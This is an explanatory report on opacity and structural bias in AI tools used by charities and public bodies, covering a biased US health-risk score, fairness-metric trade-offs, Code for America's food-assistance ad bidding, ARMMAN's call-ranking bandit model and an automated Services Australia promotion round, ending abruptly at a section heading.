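# Algorithmic transparency and structural bias in AI tools for outreach, hiring and resource allocation in public-interest organisations

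## What these tools do, and how they can be opaque and biased

Public-interest organisations, such as charities, aid agencies, schools, councils and welfare offices, exist to serve people rather than to make a profit. Many use software to help decide whom to contact, whom to hire or promote, and who gets housing, money or care. Critics raise two main concerns about this software. The first is opacity, which means that the people affected by a tool, or those using it, cannot find out how it reaches a result. The second is structural bias, a disadvantage to a group that comes from how institutions, data and rules are arranged, whether or not anyone intends it.

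### Three uses and three kinds of tool

Outreach means finding and contacting the people a service exists for. A food charity that can afford 10,000 text messages might use software to pick the households most likely to qualify for a benefit they are not claiming. In hiring and staff management, a school with 400 applications for one post might use a program to rank them, so that the head teacher reads only the top 30. Resource allocation means sharing out scarce help. A council with 50 empty flats and 2,000 households on its waiting list gives each household a score and makes offers from the top down. Mistakes in outreach are the hardest to notice, because households that were never texted don't receive a refusal letter they could complain about.

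The software behind these decisions varies. With a points score, people write the rules themselves (ten points for sleeping outdoors, five for a long-term illness), and a clerk could add up the total on paper. To build a trained prediction model, developers choose a target variable, which is the outcome they want to predict, and give a computer thousands of past cases. The computer, rather than a person, then sets the weights, finding the weighting of the inputs that best fits what happened in those cases. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can read, summarise and rate documents on instruction. If a member of staff asks it to rate an application from one to ten against the job description, the rating depends partly on that instruction and partly on patterns in the training text that nobody in the organisation chose. Tools often combine these methods; for instance,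 a points score may take its points from a statistical model.

### How far charities have adopted AI

Most charities that use AI use it for office work. In *Choosing Your AI Path*, Wong, Brine and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 917 nonprofit leaders and staff by the consultancy Bridgespan and the nonprofit technology network NTEN. More than half used AI to summarise documents, do research and support administration. Yet only 4 per cent of the 722 people who answered the question said that AI was meaningfully part of how their organisation works, and Wong and colleagues report that 8 per cent of 340 had a formal plan for introducing it. The British figure is much higher, with 79 per cent of charities routinely using AI, according to UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026), which covers a survey with 807 responses. Much of the gap is probably due to the surveys asking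 different questions. A charity where two people draft the newsletter with a chatbot counts as a routine user, but its staff would be unlikely to say that AI is meaningfully part of how it works.

The evidence on organisation size is also less contradictory than it looks. *AI Adoption in NGOs* (Rotter and Bailkoski, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that adoption was uneven and tilted towards larger organisations. *Nonprofits are building AI solutions to advance their mission—and ensure equity* (Uchida, 2025) reports the reverse from a survey by the nonprofit Fast Forward. Among organisations that use off-the-shelf tools, those with budgets under $100,000 said that 82 per cent of their employees used AI regularly, compared with 59 per cent at the largest. But in an organisation with four staff, 82 per cent is only about three people. Published research also tends to focus on custom systems,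 which larger organisations can more easily afford.

Organisations less often use these tools to make decisions about people. In *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report on interviews, held between March and May 2025, with 15 people who lead or advise on AI in such organisations. They found that the organisations used AI mostly for internal operations and data analysis, and used it for mission-critical work only in pilots with extensive human oversight. Eleven of the 15 people worked in environmental organisations, so the interviews provide less evidence about aid or welfare.

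Some large charities have gone further. The International Rescue Committee, with a budget of about $1.3 billion, uses a tool that matches Syrian refugees in Jordan to jobs. HSF, a US organisation that supports students and parents, uses AI tools to check students' documents and to manage more than 100 million emails and texts a year. More may follow, since 43 per cent of respondents to Wong and colleagues' survey expected to see effects within two years from tools that predict events and act before they occur. For now, high-stakes use is best documented in a few large charities and in public bodies, which decide about far more people and must answer to auditors, courts and journalists. In the rest of the sector, written safeguards lag behind the use of these tools.

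### Why people cannot see how a tool works

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The simplest is secrecy, where a company or agency withholds how a tool works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, because published code doesn't help a caseworker or tenant who cannot read it. The third is complexity, because even the developers of some models cannot explain in ordinary terms why one applicant scored 71 and another 68.

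Each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. Publishing how a tool works removes secrecy. A plain-language explanation, or an expert who acts for the people affected, helps with lack of expertise. Neither publication nor explanation helps much with complexity, so an organisation has to choose a simpler model or test the complex one from outside by feeding it cases and comparing the results. A points score can be secret but is seldom complex. A charity that rents a commercial language model to rate applications usually faces all three problems, as do the applicants.

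"Transparency" also covers several things that people often confuse: knowing that a tool exists, knowing its rules, and being able to contest a result. A tenant may know that the council uses a score but not what counts towards it, or may have the full list of points but no way to correct a wrong entry in her file. A right of appeal can exist without published rules, but it is hard to contest a score without knowing how it was calculated. Some laws now require a form of disclosure, but in ordinary work charities often do not mention that they use a tool at all. *Impact and trust* (Uchida, 2026) reports surveys by the Blackbaud Institute in which more than three-quarters of donors, who have more leverage over a charity than the people it serves, thought it important that nonprofits disclose when and how they use AI. Only about a quarter of nonprofit staff said they did so.

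### How inequality gets in

Bias can enter through the target variable. Databases don't directly record "need" or "good teacher", so developers pick something an institution has already recorded. If unequal treatment shaped the record, an accurate model will reproduce that inequality. For example, a hiring model trained to predict supervisors' ratings reproduces any prejudice in them.

A related problem is the use of proxies, which are data that stand in for something else, such as past spending for medical need or a name for ethnicity. Proxies limit what deleting a sensitive column from the data can achieve. In a 2020 *Nature* article, included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give the example of a parole model without data on ethnic origin. The model may still use the number of previous offences, which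 can reflect biased policing. Since most data are biased in this way, the developer must either discard nearly everything or keep biased data.

Other groups hardly appear in the data. Kusner and Loftus observe that face-detection software that struggles with Black faces probably had mostly white faces in its training data. Atif Javed, who runs the translation charity Tarjimly, told Uchida in 2025 that his greatest concern was AI that deepens inequities for refugees, immigrants and speakers of low-resource languages, "who are often invisible in data". A person with no record may get a poor prediction or none. If that person is entitled to help but is left out, this is called an exclusion error.

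Earlier decisions also affect later ones. Suppose a welfare office inspects one district twice as often as the others. It will find more irregularities there, a model trained on its files will rate the district as risky, and the office will send even more inspectors. In hiring, only people who got the job have a performance record, so the data contain no evidence that the rejected candidates would have done well.

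### A health score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined the best-known example of a badly chosen target variable, a commercial risk score that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Outside researchers usually see only the outputs of such a product, but this team also had its inputs and target variable, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital. The example is now dated, since the data are from 2013 to 2015 and the manufacturer began work on a correction after researchers showed it the problem.

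The program predicted a patient's total medical spending for the current year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of patients above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

The score predicted spending well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But it was a poor guide to illness, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so a program that predicts spending correctly will rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons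 for the lower spending, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Recorded diagnoses are an imperfect measure of illness, because people who see doctors less often receive fewer of them, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The higher figure is probably an upper limit, because the simulation used illnesses that a real tool would have had to predict. A second experiment is closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained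 three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was less effective at identifying high-cost patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for the model trained on total cost.

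Human review did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of the score. Selecting patients by worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. When it worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 per cent. Access to the target variable made this correction possible, since tests of the output alone could have exposed the gap but not explained it.

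### Measuring fairness, and why the measures conflict

An invented example shows how researchers measure unequal treatment. A welfare office uses a tool to flag claims for investigation. The office tests the tool on claims from 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, then checks every claim by hand to see which contain an overpayment.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an overpayment (base rate) | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
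| Flagged, overpayment found | 36 | 12 |
| Flagged, nothing wrong | 24 | 8 |
| Not flagged, overpayment missed | 4 | 8 |
| Not flagged, nothing wrong | 36 | 72 |
| Selection rate (not flagged) | 40% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 24 of 60 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 4 of 40 = 10% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| Overpayments among flagged claims | 36 of 60 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| Overpayments among other claims | 4 of 40 = 10% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

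The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, which in this case means being left alone. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group, here 40 divided by 80, or 0.5. US employment regulators use 80 per cent as a rule of thumb, so if 25 per cent of the most successful group get offers, at least 20 per cent of every other group should too. An employer can calculate this ratio without knowing how good anyone would have been at the job, which makes it practical for hiring but also crude.

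The false positive rate is the share of people who were not overpaid but whom the tool flags anyway, and it is four times as high in group A as in the other group. The false negative rate, the share of real overpayments that the tool misses, is higher in the other group. A tool is calibrated if a given score means the same likelihood of the outcome in every group. This tool is perfectly calibrated, since in both groups a flagged person has a 60 per cent chance of having been overpaid and an unflagged person has a 10 per cent chance.

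So a member of group A can show that the tool is unfair using the same table that the office uses to show it is fair. The news organisation ProPublica and a software company had this argument over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. The company replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they could both be right. The first finding followed from the second because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants in the data.

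The reasoning takes a few lines of arithmetic. Call the base rate p, the false negative rate FNR, the false positive rate FPR, and the share of flags that are correct PPV (positive predictive value). In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of blameless people, N × (1 − p), gives

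FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the term p/(1 − p) differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are the trivial cases of a tool whose flags are always right and a tool that flags nobody.

The office could instead adjust the tool so that group B has the same error rates as group A, 40 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives. The tool would then flag 18 of group B's 20 overpayments, along with 32 of its 80 blameless people. Flags in group B would be right 18 times out of 50, or 36 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent in group A. The tool would no longer be calibrated, and investigators would have a reason to take flags on group B less seriously.

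Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores with any number of levels. They considered three conditions, which are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of those two cases is approximately true. The proof makes no assumption about who or what assigns the scores, so the same limit applies to a panel of experienced caseworkers.

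Which measure to relax depends on what happens to a person who gets a high score. In a fraud check, a false positive puts an innocent claimant under investigation. In the hospital programme, a high score brought help, so the serious error was to miss someone who needed it. The theorem also assumes that the recorded outcome is accurate. If group A's 40 overpayments came from past files, and inspectors had searched that group harder, the base rate would partly reflect the extra searching, and a calibrated tool would reproduce that distortion. The hospital's score was also close to calibrated as a prediction of cost.

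## Outreach: food-assistance adverts in California and health calls in India

Outreach takes money or staff time, and some groups take more of these to reach than others. An organisation that uses software to get the most responses for its budget will tend to reach fewer people in those groups, even if nobody intends this. Researchers have studied this problem closely at two nonprofits. In California, Code for America advertised food assistance through Google's automated bidding. In India, the maternal health charity ARMMAN used a prediction model to choose which mothers health workers would phone.

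### Why the bidding favoured English speakers

Californians on low incomes can get help with food costs through CalFresh, the state's version of the federal programme SNAP, formerly known as food stamps. Many people who qualify never apply, partly because the process is slow and confusing. In 2014 the state and Code for America, which builds software for public services, launched GetCalFresh, a simpler online application. According to Code for America's *Shoulder to Shoulder*, GetCalFresh became the main way to apply for CalFresh online in 2019 and had helped 6.2 million people by 2025. Most of its applicants came through online adverts.

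Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, studied the Google adverts in San Diego County. (Giannella worked at Code for America.) When someone searches for a phrase such as "how to apply for food stamps", Google auctions the advertising space next to the results, and its software bids on the advertiser's behalf. The advertiser can choose between two modes. With "Target Cost-Per-Acquisition", it sets the average price it will pay for a response, and the software keeps close to that price over the month. With "Maximize Conversions", it sets a budget and gives Google a way to identify the kinds of people who responded in the past, and the software tries to get as many similar responses as the budget will buy. A response, or conversion, here means a submitted application, which the researchers often call an enrolment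 although the county still has to approve it.

If an application from a Spanish speaker costs more, software set to maximise applications per dollar will spend on English searches first, even though neither mode contains an instruction to avoid Spanish speakers. Using past responses probably has the same effect, because a record of mostly English-speaking applicants leads the software to more people like them.

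To measure the difference in cost, the researchers ran an English campaign with a budget of $385 a day and a Spanish one with $115 a day in autumn 2020. They alternated the two in four-hour blocks because some search terms, such as "SNAP", are the same in both languages and the campaigns would otherwise have bid against each other. An application through the Spanish campaign cost on average 3.8 times as much as one through the English campaign under Maximize Conversions, and 1.4 times as much under Target Cost-Per-Acquisition. These ratios are rough, since each test lasted about two weeks and the Spanish campaign brought in a few applications a day. But their direction fits the wider pattern in California, where Spanish speakers made up a smaller share of GetCalFresh applicants than of people in poverty in every county.

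Koenecke and colleagues could not establish why the Spanish adverts cost more. Fewer people may search for these terms in Spanish. Google's quality scores, which affect what an advertiser pays, may be less accurate for Spanish adverts, or its minimum prices may be biased. Testing these explanations would have required Google's internal data. Code for America could still discover the gap and move money between campaigns, because it could see what it paid and which language applicants chose on the form.

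### The price of equal reach

Under Google's default allocation, Spanish speakers submitted about 7 per cent of the applications in San Diego County, although 23 per cent of adults below the poverty line there mainly speak Spanish at home. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because bilingual people who fill in the English form count as English speakers and some people in poverty don't qualify. GetCalFresh's *CalFresh for College Students in California* (2026) lists citizenship as well as income among the regular eligibility criteria.

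GetCalFresh had about $400 a day to spend on these adverts in the county. Koenecke and colleagues estimated that spending all of it on the English campaign would bring in 36 applications from English speakers and 3 from Spanish speakers, while spending it all on the Spanish campaign would bring in 7 and 13. Each campaign attracts some speakers of the other language, because people share computers or search in one language and fill in forms in another. For budgets in between, the researchers drew a straight line between the two results. If x is the share of the budget that goes to Spanish adverts, the daily numbers are

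English speakers = 36 − 29x

Spanish speakers = 3 + 10x

Total = 39 − 19x.

To bring Spanish speakers up to 23 per cent of applicants, x must satisfy 3 + 10x = 0.23 × (39 − 19x), which gives x = 0.415.

| Share of budget on Spanish adverts | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 41.5% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
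| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Proportional reach therefore reduces applications by about 8 a day out of 39, or one in five. From one extreme to the other, English speakers submit 29 fewer applications and Spanish speakers 10 more, which is about three fewer English-speaking applicants for each additional Spanish-speaking one.

The article also gives a much higher figure for the same bidding mode, with one Spanish speaker costing as much to reach as six English speakers. This figure concerns advertising costs and doesn't follow from the numbers in the table. A charity dividing its budget needs the exchange rate of about three to one, because it describes what happens to applicants when money moves from one campaign to the other.

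The straight line is an approximation. The all-Spanish result assumes that each dollar would buy as much at $400 a day as at the $115 the researchers budgeted, which might not be true if there are few Spanish searches left to buy. The 23 per cent point is more reliable because it needs only about $166 a day.

A harder problem is that the software counts every application equally, including those that would have arrived without an advert. Someone who searches in English for how to apply for food stamps may well find the state's own website anyway. If English speakers have more ways to find out how to apply, some of the eight lost applications would still arrive, and equal reach would lose fewer applications than the table suggests. The experiment did not measure this.

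### What the public preferred, and what changed

Whether losing one application in five is acceptable is a value judgement, so Koenecke and colleagues asked the public. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans online and kept the 1,532 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Each respondent chose between six ways of dividing the budget, presented in 15 pairs. The researchers randomly varied the costs that respondents saw. Some saw one of two trade-offs from San Diego, where the researchers estimated that the money needed for one Spanish speaker would cover three or six English speakers. For comparison, others saw invented costs, under which both groups cost the same or English speakers cost more.

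When the trade-off was six to one, 27 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans preferred the division that produced the most applications. When it was three to one, the figures were 26 and 46 per cent. So most people in both parties were willing to give up some applications to reach more Spanish speakers, though only narrowly among Republicans. These estimates come from the 626 respondents who saw the San Diego costs, and the researchers adjusted them to match the US population.

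Doubling the number of English speakers given up for each Spanish speaker gained moved the results by only one or two percentage points, so respondents may have been expressing a general view about fairness rather than weighing the numbers. The researchers had also told them that Spanish speakers made up 23 per cent of the county's poor, which gave them an obvious target.

The wording of the question mattered much more. When Koenecke and colleagues asked whether to recruit one Spanish speaker or several English speakers, majorities in both parties chose the English speakers. The researchers consider the budget question more realistic because many respondents picked a middle option. Someone who attached a fixed value to each applicant would always choose an extreme, so these respondents apparently cared about the overall mix, which a choice between individuals cannot capture. That argument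 is reasonable, but a charity could get support for either policy by choosing which question to ask.

It is also unclear whose opinion should count. The researchers lacked the money to run the survey in Spanish or to seek out SNAP recipients. Respondents who had received SNAP or were Hispanic Spanish speakers answered much like everyone else, but the researchers do not consider this conclusive.

After the study, GetCalFresh shifted its Google advertising budget so that Spanish speakers' share of applicants would roughly match their share of people in poverty. Koenecke and colleagues did not report how many applications followed, so the change's predicted effect on applications remains an estimate.

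GetCalFresh no longer takes applications itself. *GetCalFresh sunset*, by the legal-aid organisation LSNC, explains that the state set 30 September 2025 as the service's last day for transmitting applications because the state's own website, BenefitsCal, was fully working. In 2026 the GetCalFresh site still offers a live chat and information in English and Spanish, and sends people to BenefitsCal to apply. Code for America still runs digital outreach for the state, where an official expects applicants to face more obstacles after the federal law H.R. 1. Someone therefore still has to decide how much of that outreach to aim at Spanish speakers.

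A charity that advertises a benefit to everyone on social media could reach mainly one group, and may not even know that there was a decision to make. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of adverts on TikTok, notes earlier findings that an advert's final audience can differ significantly from the intended one. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) explains that this can happen even when the advertiser's settings favour no group, because the platform's software chooses which eligible users see the advert. To isolate the platform's part, auditors run pairs of adverts with the same settings at the same time and compare their audiences. Earlier audits of this kind found skews by gender and race. The 2025 audit used this method to test Meta's own system for reducing such skews, including its effect on what advertisers pay, and concluded that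 platforms should disclose how they handle the trade-offs. Skews are harder to correct when a platform doesn't know its users' demographic characteristics, a problem that *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses.

### Ranking mothers by what a call would change

ARMMAN was short of staff. Its mMitra programme sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90 per cent of whom live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that about 22 per cent drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can encourage a mother to keep listening or sort out a practical problem, but few mothers can get one. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) describes a programme with 200,000 mothers enrolled and enough staff for 1,000 calls a week, or one for every 200 mothers.

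To choose them, ARMMAN and researchers from Google and Harvard built a system called SAHELI around a "restless multi-armed bandit". The name refers to a gambler with limited coins who must decide which slot machines, or one-armed bandits, to play. Here each mother is a machine and each call is a coin. "Restless" means that a mother's situation can change even if nobody calls her. Each week, the model classes a mother as engaged if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. For each of these two states, the model needs her chance of being engaged the next week with a call and without one, which makes four probabilities per mother.

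Working out the best possible schedule for thousands of mothers takes too much computation, so the system uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. It gives each mother her own score, the Whittle index, and health workers call those with the highest scores. The index is based on a hypothetical bonus that the charity would receive for every week in which it did *not* call a particular mother. A useful call would still be worth making if the bonus were tiny, but not if it were large enough. The index is the smallest bonus at which calling and not calling are equally good, so it measures how much a call is worth.

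In a hypothetical example, two mothers, Asha and Meena, have stopped listening. Asha has a 10 per cent chance of listening next week without a call and a 50 per cent chance with one. Meena, who shares a phone with her husband, has chances of 5 and 15 per cent. A call adds 40 percentage points for Asha and 10 for Meena, so Asha ranks first. A system that ranked mothers by their risk of dropping out would put Meena first, because she is less likely to come back on her own.

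The index also takes later weeks into account. Suppose that either woman, once she is listening, has an 80 per cent chance of still listening a week later, that a call makes no difference while she is listening, and that each week counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. If p is her chance of returning without a call and g is the increase a call brings, the index of a mother who has stopped listening is

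W = 0.9 × g / (1 − 0.9 × (0.8 − p)).

This gives an index of 0.97 for Asha and 0.28 for Meena. If Asha had only a 20 per cent chance of staying, her index would fall to 0.40. A mother who is almost certain to come back without help also scores low, because a call would add little.

### The field trials

ARMMAN had too few weeks of data on any one mother to estimate these probabilities. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) pooled the records of 4,238 earlier participants and sorted the women into 40 clusters by how their listening changed when nobody called. A second model assigned each new mother to a cluster using her enrolment details, including her age, education, income bracket, language, number of children and who in the family owned the phone. Her place in the queue therefore depended partly on her education and income. For a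 few clusters, the researchers had no data on what happened after a call, so they filled in the values with a rule of thumb.

They tested the system in 2021 on 23,003 mothers, randomly divided into three groups. In the first group, health workers called the mothers with the highest index. In the second, health workers made the same number of calls, about 225 a week, in order of enrolment date. ARMMAN initiated no calls to the third group. All three groups received the usual automated messages, and the staff making the calls didn't know which group a mother belonged to.

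Over seven weeks, the group without these calls had 1,944 drops in engagement, counted weekly for each mother. The index group had 622 fewer (32.0 per cent), while the group called in order of enrolment had only 101 fewer (5.2 per cent). Both called groups received roughly 1,575 calls each, so ten calls led to about four extra weeks of listening with the index and less than one without it. The index's advantage over making no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044). The index also reduced drops by 28.3 per cent compared with calling in order of enrolment, but that difference was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.098). This second comparison matters most to a charity that already makes calls and is deciding whether to add the software.

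ARMMAN put SAHELI into regular use in April 2022, and it had served more than 350,000 mothers when the project ended in summer 2025. In a later trial with 9,000 mothers, Verma and colleagues compared two ways of training the model. The standard method predicts each mother's behaviour as accurately as possible and then calculates the index. The newer one adjusts the predictions to improve the choice of whom to call, even if some predictions become less accurate. Compared with no calls, the newer method reduced drops in engagement by 31 per cent and the standard one by 10 per cent. The benefit of this kind of software can evidently vary considerably with its design and between trials.

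Listening is still only a proxy for health. Researchers had always measured the programme's performance by listenership, according to *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024). Verma and colleagues later reported interviews with 1,554 mothers, including some who had received calls and some whom the model would have selected but nobody called. Those who received calls scored higher on still taking calcium after the birth (0.306 against 0.244) and on knowing their baby's weight (0.836 against 0.766). The difference for iron tablets was less certain (p = 0.098). The interviews also covered other health topics, and asking many questions can produce a few favourable differences by chance. Still, the results suggest that the calls improved some of the mothers' health knowledge and habits as well as keeping them listening.

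### Who did not get a call

In the first week of the 2021 trial, the index directed every call to mothers who had stopped listening, all from four clusters. The calls made in order of enrolment reached 20 clusters, and 64 per cent went to mothers who had stopped listening. Mate and colleagues present the narrow selection as a strength because the model selected the clusters where a call was most likely to work. By week seven, 31.2 per cent of the non-listening mothers selected by the index in the first week were listening again, compared with 13.7 per cent of those called in order of enrolment.

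But they did not report how the selected mothers differed from the rest in income, education or language, and neither did Verma and colleagues' review of the whole project. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) notes that ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, so differences in these can't be checked. Not collecting them protects the mothers' privacy, but nobody can tell from the data whether education or phone ownership acts as a proxy for caste. The published evidence therefore doesn't show whether SAHELI neglected a particular social group.

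There are reasons to suspect that some of the poorest mothers ranked low. ARMMAN also sorts mothers by risk, and *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024) reports that the charity expected those with risk scores of 2 or 3 to benefit most from a call, but recognised that a mother with a score of 3 might lack the means to follow the advice. If the model wrongly ranked a cluster low, the charity would collect little evidence to correct it, just as an employer learns little about the applicants it rejects. Whatever her ranking, any mother can ring ARMMAN and hang up, and a health worker will call her back. In the trial, however, such requests amounted to less than a tenth of the calls the charity initiated in either group, and a mother who has lost interest or has no phone of her own is unlikely to make one.

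Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, found a related problem in reminders to renew SNAP benefits. A reminder's value is the increase in a person's chance of renewing multiplied by how much the benefit helps that person. Suppose one family would gain $300 a month and a reminder raises its chance of renewing by 5 percentage points, while another would gain $100 and a reminder raises its chance by 20 points. The expected gains are $15 and $20, so targeting by expected gain sends the reminder to the family that needs the money less. In Zhou's data, responsiveness to reminders matched the benefit less closely for nonwhite recipients, and simple targeting created substantial gaps in access. She recommends measuring the two factors separately before choosing a remedy. If a family would gain a lot but ignores text messages, a visit or a simpler form may help more than higher priority for reminders.

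Several researchers who worked with ARMMAN have since tried to build equal treatment into the ranking. In *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Singh, Tambe and Taneja add a penalty that grows as the mothers selected for calls differ more from all those enrolled. They measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. In one common form, if half of all enrolled mothers had little schooling, the penalty would be zero if those mothers received half of the calls, and 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19, if they received only a fifth. In *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead divide the budget of calls between groups while the model is learning. They report that this greatly improves equity "with little sacrifice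 in utility".

That would mean equal reach reduces the overall benefit much less than in San Diego, where it lowered applications by a fifth. The claim is plausible because calls are so scarce that each group probably contains enough responsive mothers to use up its share. But this also shows a limit of group fairness, because if Meena's group also contains many women like Asha, it can receive its full share of calls without Meena ever getting one.

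*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* describes a method that gives the charity more control over how calls are distributed. The software shows ARMMAN's service call manager how the calls would be divided among risk groups, and the manager can ask for a different balance. It then calculates how much weight to give each mother's listening so that the ranking produces that balance, and repeats the process until the manager approves. The researchers tested this on the records of 2,127 mothers in Mumbai. The fairness methods above have also been tested only on existing or simulated data, so none of this work shows how mothers would fare if health workers followed the fairer lists.

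## Staff decisions that employees could not check: Services Australia and Houston's schools

A mother never finds out that ARMMAN's software has ranked her low, but employees usually learn that they have missed a promotion or received a bad rating, and some have a right to challenge it. How useful that right is depends on how much of the decision they can check. At Australia's national welfare agency, staff who lost out in a partly automated promotion round could ask a committee to compare the candidates again. Teachers in Houston, Texas, had a right to a hearing but could not verify the score that put their jobs at risk.

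### A promotion round without a selection panel

Services Australia pays welfare benefits and employs more than 34,000 people. In December 2020 it advertised jobs at levels 5 and 6 of the Australian Public Service, the two grades just below executive level, and about 18,000 people applied. Normally a panel of staff would sift the applications and hold interviews. To save staff time and fill posts faster, the agency instead paid an outside firm to run the whole selection online.

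The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) describes a series of assessments that used AI-assisted and automated techniques. They included psychometric tests (standardised tests of ability or personality), questionnaires and video answers that candidates recorded on their own. Candidates who fell below the pass mark on any assessment went no further. The rating on the last assessment decided who entered the "merit pools" from which the agency would fill vacancies.

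A series of pass marks can exclude good people even if each test is fairly accurate. If four steps each wrongly fail one strong candidate in ten, and the mistakes are independent, only 66 per cent of the strong candidates (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the pool. Separate pass marks prevent an excellent work record from making up for an awkward video, as it could with a combined score.

From August 2021 the agency promoted 747 existing public servants from the pools. The Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official who reviews employment decisions in the federal public service, received 279 applications for review. Employees who win a promotion in a bulk round may also apply, to keep a claim on another post in case a colleague successfully challenges their promotion, so the 279 applications are not a count of complaints. Across all agencies that year, 84 per cent of eligible applications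 were of this kind, and most such applications lapse. Sixteen committees reviewed 115 of the 747 promotions, upheld 104 and overturned 11.

### What the committees could judge

Each committee had three independent members. They worked from the job description, the selection records and referees' reports, and candidates could add a statement with new evidence. The committee could also hold interviews. It could overturn a promotion only if it found that another employee in the review was better suited to the job, and the agency had to follow its decision. The members didn't need to understand the recruitment firm's software, because they compared the candidates afresh.

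Committees overturned 11 of the 115 decisions, or 9.6 per cent, compared with 1 of 154, or 0.6 per cent, in all the other promotion reviews that year. The Merit Protection Commissioner concluded that the selection process "was not always meeting its key objective" of finding the best candidates. She met with Services Australia several times about the design of the process, including how well the tests matched the work and how the agency measured overall suitability. The agency then reviewed its recruitment and changed its plans for future bulk rounds.

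The error rate for the whole round could be higher or lower than 9.6 per cent. Committees compared each promoted employee only with colleagues who were part of the review, so they could not identify a better candidate who had never applied for one. That would make the true rate higher. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to ask for a review, so the 632 unreviewed promotions may have been sounder. Committees could also consider evidence that the online tests had not collected, so an overturned promotion doesn't prove that a test wrongly scored the evidence it did collect.

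Only permanent federal employees at level 5 or below could ask for a review, which excluded outside applicants whom the tests had rejected. Eligible employees had to apply within 14 days of the official notice and for a location they had originally applied for.

The Commissioner did not publish which step went wrong. The AI-assisted part may have misjudged people, but an ordinary psychometric test with a badly chosen pass mark could have had the same effect. The round is good evidence that the process sometimes failed to select on merit. The Commissioner's account has no breakdown by sex, ethnicity or disability, so it does not show whether there was structural bias against a protected group.

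### The union's account and the agency's later tools

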